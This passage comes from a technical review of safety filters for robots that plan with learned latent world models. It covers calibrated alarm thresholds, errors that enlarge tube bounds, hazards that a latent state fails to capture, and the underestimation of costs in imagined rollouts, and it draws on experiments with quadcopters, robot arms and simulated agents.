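| Alarm, with recovery towards recorded safe flights | 14% |

If the 10% missed-harm rate had still applied to the planner that stayed out of the flagged region, only about 5% of its flights would have collided. But this planner took new routes and collided more often, with collisions clustered at the corners of obstacles, which the flagged region did not cover. The planner used known equations of motion, so errors in a learned world model did not cause these collisions.

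The safety critic did hardly better than no protection, even though the risk it predicted stayed low. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the recovery policy chose unfamiliar actions whose danger the critic underestimated. The critic came from Recovery RL, but this isn't a fair test of that method, which normally trains the critic on hundreds of violations and keeps updating it.

The best method used the original planner until its planned path entered the flagged region. Up to that point the flights were like those in the calibration data, so the threshold still applied. The quadcopter then steered towards the nearest recorded safe flight, with a constraint to keep out of the flagged region. Over a larger set of simulated flights, the collision rate was close to ε times the original rate, as expected if nearly all collisions came from missed alarms.

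The researchers also flew a real quadcopter 30 times around a table, a ladder and a gate, after one of them labelled 100 simulated flights. It flew higher over the table than the original policy did in simulation, and it no longer went through the ladder. Its danger score occasionally crossed the threshold, probably because the real quadcopter moved slightly differently from the simulated one. They did not fly the original policy on the real quadcopter.

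#### Correcting for a new policy

A designer who knows how a new policy's choices differ from the calibration data can correct the threshold. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with a released world model and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. Using a sample of mostly small movements, they calibrated a bound that should contain the model's prediction error 90% of the time. On a test sample of mostly large movements, the bound contained the error only 55% of the time, although neither the model nor the robot had changed.

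Weighting each calibration case by how common it was in the test sample relative to the calibration sample restored coverage to 91%, even when a classifier estimated the weights. However, the weighting reduced the effective size of the calibration sample from 500 draws to about 73.

This experiment resampled recorded movements and did not run a new policy. It also needs every action of the new policy to be possible under the old one. A planner that finds a rare gap in the predictor may choose actions that the old policy almost never took. Calibrating on the planner's own plans would address this, but a new threshold changes which plans the planner chooses, so the designer would have to recalibrate.

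### Allowing for model error as well

A threshold on the failure classifier covers only the classifier's mistakes. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, also calibrate the errors of the world model. Their planner, SLS², works as follows:

1. Train a failure classifier on latent states, using equal numbers of safe and violating images, and set its threshold by ranking held-out violations.
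2. Measure how far the world model's one-step predictions were from the real next latent states in held-out data, and use conformal calibration to find a region that should contain the next error.
3. Plan a path together with a feedback controller, and compute a tube around the path that contains every state to which errors of this size could lead.
4. Accept the plan only if the whole tube passes the classifier's threshold and stays within the part of latent space that the calibration data cover.

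If the chance of leaving the tube is at most δ/T at each step, the total chance over T steps is at most δ. With a hypothetical δ of 10% and 15 steps, the limit is 0.67% per step, and calibrating to that limit requires at least 149 cases.

They tested SLS² on three simulated tasks with about 35 trials each. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint within a range of angles, a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while carrying a cube, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of trials without a violation:

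| Task | SLS² | Same planner without the tube | Latent safety filter | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Cube | 94 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Rope | 100 | 69 | 37 | 54 |

The second column gives the most informative comparison. Removing the tube raised violations in the cube task from 6% to 69%, so most of the safety there came from allowing for the model's errors. SLS² completed only slightly fewer rope trials with the tube (89%) than without it (92%). Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter did worse on the rope than no constraint at all. According to Nath and colleagues, its critic could not distinguish safe states from unsafe ones in that task.

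These are good results, but 35 safe trials out of 35 are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%. The theorem is also narrower than the title suggests. It bounds only the chance that the real latent state leaves the tube, so the classifier can still rate a harmful state inside the tube as safe. It further assumes that errors during planning resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues make this more plausible by collecting those data from randomised movements and keeping the plan within familiar states, but the planner could still favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

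### Thresholds from safe runs

For many robots, designers have plenty of recordings of normal work but hardly any of failures. They can set the alarm threshold by ranking scores from normal runs, but this bounds the false-alarm rate, not the missed-harm rate.

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, calibrated a failure-detection threshold for a remotely operated two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. The main failure was dropping a cable. They trained a world model only on normal runs and used its uncertainty about the next latent state as the danger score. They scored each run by its highest smoothed uncertainty and set the threshold at the level that 85% of normal calibration runs stayed below.

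Across 32 splits of the normal runs, the system flagged an average of 95.1% of the failed runs and correctly passed 87.9% of the normal ones. The test set had only nine failures and seven normal runs, so missing one failure lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points. The threshold also came from only seven runs, too few for a ranking-based threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 8.

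A threshold set from normal runs does little to predict how many harms a score will miss, as the comparison with other scores shows. Ward and colleagues calibrated an autoencoder's reconstruction error in the same way. Its false-alarm rate was not much higher, at 19% against 12%, but it caught only 46% of the failures.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate the exchangeability assumption, and that worn hardware or a different operator could shift the scores. *Foresight* (2026), which calibrates a failure detector for long robot tasks on successful runs, has the same limitation. One response to such shifts is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold during use.

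Ward and colleagues had recorded nine failures, just enough to bound the missed-harm rate at 10% by setting the threshold at the lowest of the nine scores. But that would have left no failures to test the threshold on.

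## Harm that the latent state does not show

Conformal calibration can limit missed harms even when a predictor has no information about the danger, but the filter then has to refuse most safe actions too. A better threshold cannot help if the latent state is the same in a safe situation and a harmful one. This can happen in three ways:

- The sensors never carried the information. A colour camera does not measure the temperature of a pan.
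- The encoder discarded it. An obstacle appears in the image, but the latent state does not record where it is.
- The harm becomes visible only when it happens. A camera can see spilled rice, but it cannot see whether an opaque bottle is full.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish two resulting failures. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the robot is violating a constraint now. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognise a violation but cannot reliably predict it. Wang and colleagues warn that an encoder that serves the task well may have discarded features a cost head needs, because a feature that is irrelevant to reward may still matter for the safety cost.

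### One latent state, one verdict

Suppose an encoder gives the same latent state z to two scenes of a ball rolling through a maze, one with a block in the ball's path and one with the block elsewhere. A push u is harmful in the first scene and safe in the second. A filter whose output depends only on z and u must accept or reject the push in both scenes, so it either misses the harm in the first or raises a false alarm in the second.

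Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out that this applies to safety critics, barrier functions and monitors of the world model's errors, because all of them use only the latent state and the action.

A predicted probability can still be right on average. If 30% of the situations that share a latent state are harmful, the best prediction is 0.3. The planner gets this same prediction for all of them, so it can only accept or reject the harmful and safe situations together.

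Two situations that produce the same current image may differ in what the robot observed earlier, and a recurrent world model can tell them apart if its memory keeps that difference. If the observations differ but the latent states are the same, a second encoder given the same images as the first may recover the information that the first one dropped. No encoder can separate two situations in which everything the robot has observed is the same, so the robot then needs another sensor.

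### Overheating wax

Kim and colleagues tested an estimation gap on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not allowed to get hotter than 72 °C. The arm carried a colour camera and an infrared camera, and they recorded 180 movements in which a person lifted the pan straight up. They labelled the wax as overheated when its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75, which corresponds to 72 °C.

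They then trained two world models, one on colour images alone and one on both kinds of image, and built a latent safety filter on each. The task policy held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to detect the danger and lift the pan. It did so in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

#### Measuring what an image reveals

To find out how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y, Kim and colleagues estimated their mutual information as a share of the most it could be:

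I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the image gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. H(Y | X) is hard to compute, so the estimate uses the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier on the encoded image instead. Apart from sampling error, this loss cannot be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the estimate is a lower bound.

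| Measure | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

An accuracy of 87% makes the colour camera look adequate, while the mutual information makes clear that it is not.

Kim and colleagues argue that mutual information also separates the cameras more sharply than balanced accuracy does. This is less convincing, because guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, not 0. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the balanced accuracies are 0.25 and 0.97, an even wider gap. The estimates are also rough, since the test set was a tenth of 40 recordings.

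Because the classifier reads the encoded image, a low score could mean either that the camera captured no useful clue or that the encoder discarded one. For wax, the first explanation is more likely, since colour reveals little until part of the wax has visibly melted.

#### Knowing what to do without knowing when

The colour-only model also raised false alarms in 17% of the safe cases when it predicted 16 steps ahead, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. Both models missed about a fifth of the unsafe cases. In one recording, the robot lifted the pan to safety, but the colour-only model still predicted that the wax would overheat. Such predictions give a recovery policy little training signal for lifting the pan.

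Kim and colleagues therefore trained a third world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The normalised mutual information of its encoded images was only 0.15, no better than before, because the extra training cannot add temperature information to a colour image. However, the model became better at predicting how actions affect safety. Its F1 score for predictions 16 steps ahead rose from 0.90 to 0.94, with "safe" as the positive class.

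The third model's filter learned what action to take, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was and so did not learn when to intervene. The filter with both cameras intervened at an average infrared brightness of 0.70, close to the limit of 0.75, with little variation. The third model's filter, trained on infrared reconstruction, intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation almost three times as large.

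The perfect lift rate is a lenient measure of this method. A filter that lifted the pan immediately in every trial would also score 20 out of 20, because lifting was never wrong. Kim and colleagues also report results from each filter's best training checkpoint, which may not be its last.

#### A filter that avoids seeing the harm

A simulated version of the problem led to stranger behaviour. A vehicle warms up inside a hot circle and cools down outside it, and it must not overheat. Infrared images show the vehicle's heat directly, but in the colour images an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the circle.

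The filter learned to accelerate out of the circle when it had both kinds of image, but with colour images alone it learned to stop inside, where the vehicle kept heating up without ever looking burnt. This is worse than occasionally missing a harm, because the recovery policy learned to put the vehicle where its predictor could not detect the failure.

### An opaque bottle of rice

Kim and colleagues studied a prediction gap using the rice-pouring robot and its shielding method, in which a fallback policy takes over if the next chunk of actions looks dangerous. The bottle may be full or empty, and the camera cannot show which. A second world model also received images from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. The team recorded 650 pouring and tilting movements, half of them with an empty bottle, and counted more than five visible grains of rice as a spill.

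Camera data is excellent for recognising a spill that has already happened. Its normalised mutual information with the safety label was 0.962, compared with 0.221 for touch alone. On held-out recordings, predictions 16 steps ahead also looked equally good with or without touch, with F1 scores of 0.991 for the camera and touch together and 0.988 for the camera alone.

The robot tipped a full bottle 50 times without a safety filter. The camera-only model gave more than half of the spill-causing action chunks a spill probability below 0.2. The model with touch rated only one that low.

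The hidden contents alone may not explain such low ratings. If full and empty bottles had undergone the same movements in training, an ideal camera-only predictor would give about 0.5 to a movement that is certain to spill a full bottle. Ratings below 0.2 therefore suggest that the model also underestimated the risk for other reasons, such as difficulty predicting exactly when rice starts to fall.

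#### The price of calibration

Kim and colleagues used the 50 spills to set a threshold for each model, with a target of at most 12% missed harms. The threshold came out at 0.02 for the camera and 0.24 for camera and touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one:

| Filter | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: pouring allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
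| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for missed harms. But the camera-only filter allowed almost the same share of movements with a full bottle as with an empty one, as one would expect if it could not tell them apart. It prevented spills by refusing nearly every movement. Even with touch, the robot refused to pour from the empty bottle in 40% of trials.

Another option is to plan for several futures that are consistent with what the robot can see. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) tested robust optimisation in latent space on a deterministic system, where the uncertainty came only from partial observability and model approximation. The optimisation made the safety filter more effective. However, this approach does not supply the missing information, so the robot can still be needlessly cautious, for example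 by planning for a full bottle when the bottle is empty.

### When the encoder discards what the camera saw

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of information loss in LeWorldModel, a world model that learns by predicting its own next latent state instead of reconstructing images. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every image the same latent state, so the training includes a term that keeps the latent states varied.

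The test scene had a white ball that bounced around by itself and a red ball that moved only when the agent pushed it. The agent had to bring the red ball to a target. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of images and found that the latent states varied, but the distance between them had a rank correlation of almost exactly zero with the change in the red ball's position, compared with 0.40 for the white ball.

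With a planning horizon of four steps, the agent reached the target in only 1.1% of episodes. Zhu and colleagues then added a small network to predict the positions and sizes of both balls from the latent state, and trained it together with the world model. The success rate rose to 92.4%. On four more common tasks, where the original model already worked, the gain was only 2 to 5 percentage points.

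This experiment measured whether the red ball arrived but not whether it hit the white one, so it provides evidence about lost information rather than direct evidence about safety. The correction also slightly weakened the correlation with the white ball's position, from 0.42 to 0.33, because the latent state now had to represent both balls.

### How much caution a latent state forces

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian developed a measure of how often safe and harmful actions look alike in a given latent space. Because an encoder rarely maps two images to exactly the same latent state, they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful action.

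Suppose 100 safe and 10 harmful actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain harmful actions, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and misses no recorded harm. Such a filter must refuse every action in any cell that contains a recorded harmful one, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly this share.

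The measure has two weaknesses. First, a single harmful action can cause a filter to refuse every action in its cell. In the example, a filter allowed to miss the one harm in cell B would refuse only 20% of the safe actions. Second, the overlap depends on the size of the cells, and it would be zero for any encoder if each cell held only one action. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it is not a fixed property of one encoder.

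#### Three places for the safety labels

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three designs in the ball maze. A block stood in a random place in each episode. It appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed, which the encoders also received. The designs differ in what the safety labels train:

- a classifier that reads the latent state of a finished world model, which stays unchanged
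- the world model itself, through an extra output that predicts the label, so that planner and filter share one latent state
- a separate encoder, which learns from the labels alone and sits beside an unchanged world model

As an example of the separate encoder, they cite *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025).

They recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of them harmful, and calibrated a filter on each latent state to miss 2% of harms. They used the same planner throughout.

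| Measure | Classifier on world model | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Missed harms, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Missed harms caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target, within sampling error, but two missed many of the harms involving the block. Those two could meet the overall target because the ball's position and speed are enough to predict most contacts with walls.

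#### Moving only the block

The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, speed and action. Only the block's position differed, which made the action harmful in one scene and safe in the other.

In the original world model's latent space, the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter refused both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116, so it was wrong about exactly one scene in every pair. The jointly trained model separated 10% of the pairs, and the separate encoder separated 86%. The block was clearly visible in all the images, so the encoder caused the failure.

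#### Limits of the comparison

This experiment is good evidence that adding safety labels to a world model's training does not guarantee a useful latent state, but weaker evidence that a separate encoder is generally better. It used one maze, one type of world model and one weight for the label loss, with a single training run for each of the first two designs. The separate encoder was also a convolutional network instead of a transformer, so the placement of the labels may not explain the whole difference.

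The refusal rates depend on the classifier as well as the latent state. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the true state, including the block's position, compared with 16.1% with the separate encoder. The true state contains all the information needed, so the classifier evidently did not use it well. The separate encoder's advantage disappeared at a looser target, where the filters could miss 20% of harms and all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

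### When a latent guarantee holds in the real system

A proof that a latent state stays in a safe region does not by itself guarantee that the robot does. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the guarantee also holds for the robot.

Let B(z) be a barrier function, which is positive in the certified region of latent space. The controller keeps the latent model inside the region by making sure that B never falls faster than αB. Let e be the largest error in the model's predicted speed of the latent state, and L the steepest slope of B. In the real system, the barrier then satisfies

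dB/dt ≥ −αB − Le.

At B = −Le/α, the right-hand side is zero, so B cannot fall further. The real system may leave the certified region, but only by a margin of Le/α. A designer can allow for this by shrinking the region.

In an example by Lutkus and colleagues, two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps their relative position and the heading of the controlled car, and B is the distance between the cars minus a threshold. With L = 1, e = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the threshold must be 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. In a simulation where a disturbance constantly pushed the cars toward each other, the controlled car kept the required distance and reached its goal.

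The proof also requires that the encoder map no unsafe real state to a latent state in the region, including the margin. The two-car encoder meets this condition because it preserves information about the distance between the cars, but the maze encoder that lost the block would not.

#### A perfect model with no warning

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) uses a pole balanced on a cart to show how serious the consequences can be when the encoder condition fails. The cart must stay on a track that extends 2 metres to either side, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Without friction, the cart's position and speed do not affect how the pole moves, so the latent model can predict the latent state perfectly even though that state does not show whether the cart is still on the track.

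Two runs of the system started with the same pole angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 metres to one side, moving at half a metre per second. The latent states and actions were identical throughout, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds. The model's prediction error was zero, and no monitor that uses only latent states and actions could have distinguished the runs.

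A discarded quantity is less dangerous if it settles down by itself, because it can then reduce safety only by a limited amount. It is also less dangerous if it later affects the latent state, because a system with memory can then infer it. There is no remedy when the quantity never influences the latent state, grows without limit and makes the system less safe as it grows. For linear systems, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that, under some technical conditions, a latent guarantee carries over with a finite margin exactly when safety does not depend on any hidden, growing quantity.

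#### The second margin

They add a margin for what the encoder discards. Let m(x) be the true safety margin of a real state x, negative when the state is unsafe. For each latent state z, the designer picks one reference state among the reachable real states that share it. The fiber defect D(z) is the most by which m can fall below the reference state's margin among those states. If B(z) is never higher than the margin of the reference state, then

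m(x) ≥ B(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Le/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect. In one example, the barrier is 0.5 and a hidden quantity can lower the true margin by up to 0.4, so the true margin is at least 0.1. If the defect were 0.6, the barrier would still be 0.5, but the system could be unsafe.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian estimated both margins for learned encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. They trained 30 encoders normally and 30 with an extra loss that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. The extra loss reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, on a scale where the true margin is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends.

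With the extra loss, the estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders. Without it, they left none for any of the 29 encoders that the researchers could evaluate. The model's prediction error did not reflect this difference and was slightly larger, on average, for the better encoders.

The researchers estimated the margins from samples, so these numbers are not guarantees. All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the extra loss did not change the observed safety. The encoders received the true state instead of images. Lutkus and colleagues likewise leave images and partial observability to future work, so neither theorem yet covers the recurrent, image-based world models that most latent safety filters use.

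### When joint training helps

Joint training clearly worked for the cart encoders and the two-ball scene, but it barely helped in the ball maze. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the failure classifier together with the colour-only world model, letting the classifier's gradient update the whole model, and the filter still failed in 17 of 20 trials. Training the same kind of model to reconstruct infrared images fixed the recovery policy. Similarly, Huang, Wang and colleagues train PIGDreamer's camera-based latent state to resemble one computed with extra information.

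The kind of target may explain why joint training worked well when the model had to predict a physical quantity, such as a position or a heat image, and much less well when it had to predict a yes-or-no safety label. A position gives the encoder something to learn from in every image. In the maze, a label predictor can get most labels right from the ball's position and speed, so training does little to make the encoder represent the block. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

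Even a latent state that represents the hazard may not be enough for planning. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an obstacle-detection head together with a driving world model in the CARLA simulator. The head's ROC-AUC was 0.85 on latent states corrected by observed images, but on imagined latent states it fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15. The car avoided none of the obstacles by itself, but all 28 when the simulator supplied their coordinates.

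Part of the decline may come from the head, which was trained only on corrected states. The planner also favored imagined states that resembled obstacle-free driving instead of using the head's output as a cost, so the experiment does not show how well the car would have done with a direct penalty for predicted obstacles. Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model. Still, the encoder had kept much of the information about the obstacle, and some of it was gone after one imagined step.

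## When imagined futures depart from real ones

Even a perfect cost head gives no warning of a hazard if the world model wrongly predicts that the robot will pass beside it.

### How small errors build up

In an imagined rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. Suppose a robot moves 5 centimetres per step, and its world model gets each turn wrong by one degree, always in the same direction. After one step, the predicted position is off by about a millimetre. The heading is off by two degrees on the second step and three on the third, so the position error grows to about 10 centimetres after 15 steps and 40 centimetres after 30.

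A standard bound describes this growth. Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step from a real state, and L the most by which one predicted step can multiply the distance between two states. Then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + ε,

and a rollout that starts without error is off by at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) after H steps. For 15 steps, the sum in brackets is 7.9 if L is 0.9, 15 if L is 1, and 32 if L is 1.1. A small L stops errors from growing, but it doesn't make a model accurate. A model that predicts the same state whatever happens has an L of zero, and its ε may be as large as the room.

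Wang and colleagues distinguish this accumulation of error inside the model from closed-loop amplification, in which a badly chosen action changes the real state and therefore the next observation. Replanning from each new image removes the error accumulated in imagination but does not undo the effects of actions already taken.

Shmueli and Shperberg work out what such errors can do to a predicted cost. For imagined rollouts with 14 costs and γ = 0.99, the real and imagined totals differ by at most

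13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P.

ε_c limits the cost head's average error per step, and c_max is the range of possible costs per step. ε_P limits the average error in the transition model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c_max is 1 and ε_c and ε_P are both 0.01, the cost head contributes 0.13 and the transition model 0.83.

Once ε_P exceeds 0.16, this bound is too loose to subtract from the cost limit as a safety margin, because it is larger than the biggest gap any model could produce. On a simulated running robot, the best upper estimate of ε_P that Shmueli and Shperberg could obtain from training logs was 0.73 for each of the two agents controlling it, so they measured the gap directly.

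### Which part of the model failed?

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match what would really happen, and they trace these errors to different stages of the model.

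Errors can start in the first stage, the encoder and decoder, which compress and reconstruct an image. Given a maze it had never seen, the model could place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. The scene is then wrong before the transition model predicts anything. The transition model can also fail by ignoring the action and predicting much the same future whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang test for this by shuffling the actions among examples and checking whether the prediction error rises. A long rollout can also include impossible events, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

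Some of these failures matter more to a cost head than others. A faulty decoder is harmless if the head reads the latent state directly, but an encoder that represents one set of walls as another can hide a hazard. Hansen and Wang's reconstruction test checks the encoder and decoder together, so it can't show which is at fault. A transition model that ignores actions makes the predicted costs useless for planning, because every candidate plan gets nearly the same predicted cost.

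#### Detecting the failures

Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction is still shifting late in the process that generates it
- how much the prediction varies when the model repeats it with different random noise

Each of the three signals is divided by the amount of movement in the scene, because busy scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, so a strong signal usually meant a poor rollout. Because the sequences came from all 200 tasks, part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, which would not help a robot identify bad moments within its own task.

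*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network on real transitions to estimate whether a predicted latent state could follow from the current one. The network detected bad predictions in two navigation environments with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.80. Errors were more concentrated in long rollouts, where the most suspicious fifth of the image patches accounted for more than 80% of the total error, compared with about a third for a single step.

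This detector doesn't use the action, which limits its usefulness for safety. If the model predicts that a car has stopped when it has kept going, the predicted state still looks possible, because the car could have reached it by braking. Alrasheed and colleagues also tried checking predictions against the action, but this added little in their deterministic environments.

#### Preventing them with more data

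Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from a shortage of data in some regions. Their original training drew frames at random, which favoured tasks with long episodes. When they trained the model further, drawing equally from every task, rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Some of this gain came from the extra training itself. They trained another version for just as long but used the new sampling only for the encoder and decoder, and it gained 0.42 decibels. The new sampling for the transition model therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

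They then adapted the model to ten new tasks, using 50 recorded episodes of each, and compared several ways to collect the data. Rollout quality below is relative to repeating the last image. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and a random policy scores 0.12.

| Added data | Rollout quality (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
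| Actions chosen to raise the first warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these | +4.0 | 0.39 |

Collecting data where the model was weak worked nearly as well as recording an expert. Data from random actions made the rollouts far more accurate, even on recordings of experts and humans, yet the planner did worse than with no new data. Each score averages only 30 episodes, so the drop could be noise, but average image accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well a planner will perform with a model. None of these tests included a safety cost or a real robot.

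### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Many pessimistic agents and filters rely on ensemble disagreement to show where a world model is unreliable. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still works late in a rollout. They used the recurrent state-space model, the design behind the Dreamer agents, in its original form and in the later form with discrete codes. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and to make three simulated robots run or hop. For each task, they trained five agents with different random seeds.

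An ensemble of five extra networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty score. For each trained agent, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They ran ten imagined 50-step rollouts from each, then carried out the same actions in the simulator. An additional output decoded the robot's body position from the latent state, so they could compare the imagined positions with the simulated ones.

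When rollouts started from familiar states, the position error grew steadily while the ensemble's disagreement stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the same low level, although the position error kept growing. By the later steps, disagreement was of almost no use for detecting that a rollout had gone wrong.

Berger and colleagues explain this with what they call an attractor. When they plotted the latent states in two dimensions, rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards familiar regions, where the ensemble members agree. In contrast, an ensemble that predicted joint readings instead of latent states on a similar running robot became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least makes the failure visible. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the plots are only qualitative evidence, and the measured gap between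 error and disagreement is the firmer result.

This doesn't contradict Hansen and Wang. Their signals helped predict which sequences would go badly, and Berger and colleagues agree that disagreement is informative about a single transition. The problem arises when an agent adds up disagreement along a rollout as if the sum measured the total error. A method such as ActSafe, which adds disagreement to the predicted cost at each step, may penalise the first unfamiliar steps but add almost no penalty for the error they cause in later predictions. LAMBDA, which uses the worst of several sampled models, has a related problem if all of its models drift towards the same familiar states.

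#### Too much reward, and perhaps too little cost

Imagined rollouts also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues compared predicted and real rewards over rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per agent. The predictions were accurate when real images corrected the latent state at every step, but too high on average without these corrections. The likely reason is that imagined rollouts drift towards familiar states, which tend to have high reward because a trained agent's data consist largely of successful behaviour.

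The experiment measured reward and had no safety costs, so it doesn't show that world models underestimate cost, though this is a reasonable inference for an agent whose recent data are mostly safe. If a walking robot rarely falls, a rollout that begins with a stumble may drift back to normal walking, and the predicted cost then omits the fall. But if the data are full of accidents, rollouts could drift toward those familiar accidents and make the predicted cost too high.

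### Do world models underestimate cost?

Shmueli and Shperberg provide the most direct evidence. They compared imagined and real costs in 18 training runs of CA-MAMBA, which trains a team of agents in imagination. One task was a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, where the cost was mainly the number of soldiers lost. In the other, two agents shared control of the joints of a simulated running robot with a speed limit.

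The imagined cost was below the real cost in 17 of the 18 runs, and the exception had almost no real cost. In the runs where the algorithm adjusted the penalty weight, the model underestimated the cost by 33% in the battle and by an average of 35% for the robot. The robot's three runs varied widely, with shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%.

In the battle, the cost head did not cause the shortfall. Its average error was less than 1% of the real cost on latent states corrected by real observations, and the transition model's estimated bias was in the right direction to explain the shortfall. For the robot, the measured one-step errors of the cost head and the transition model add up to only about 0.002 per rollout, but the real cost exceeded the imagined cost by 0.020. Some of this difference may come from the method, which estimates one-step errors from stored experience and spreads each episode's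 real cost evenly over its steps.

An underestimate of this kind undermines any penalty weight that depends on imagined costs, as in SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag. Shmueli and Shperberg tried both ways of setting the weight, with three runs each:

| Task and cost limit | Weight set from real cost | Weight set from imagined cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battle, limit 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Robot, limit 5 | 18 | 29 |
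| Robot, limit 25 | 17 | 87 |

Real costs were higher in all three rows when the algorithm relied on imagined costs, but the runs varied so much that no single row is convincing.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a policy on the summed cost of 10 to 20 imagined steps was less stable and less safe than training it on the cost of one randomly chosen step. The paper attributes this to both accumulated prediction error and gradients that grow out of control as they pass back through many steps. The gradients probably explain the difference better, because a randomly chosen step is, on average, as deep in the rollout as the steps in the full sum, so using it doesn't avoid the accumulated error.

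### UNISafe: treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Three recent safety filters try to correct for model error while the robot is running. All build on Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filter, but each uses a different signal to decide how far to trust that filter's reachability critic.

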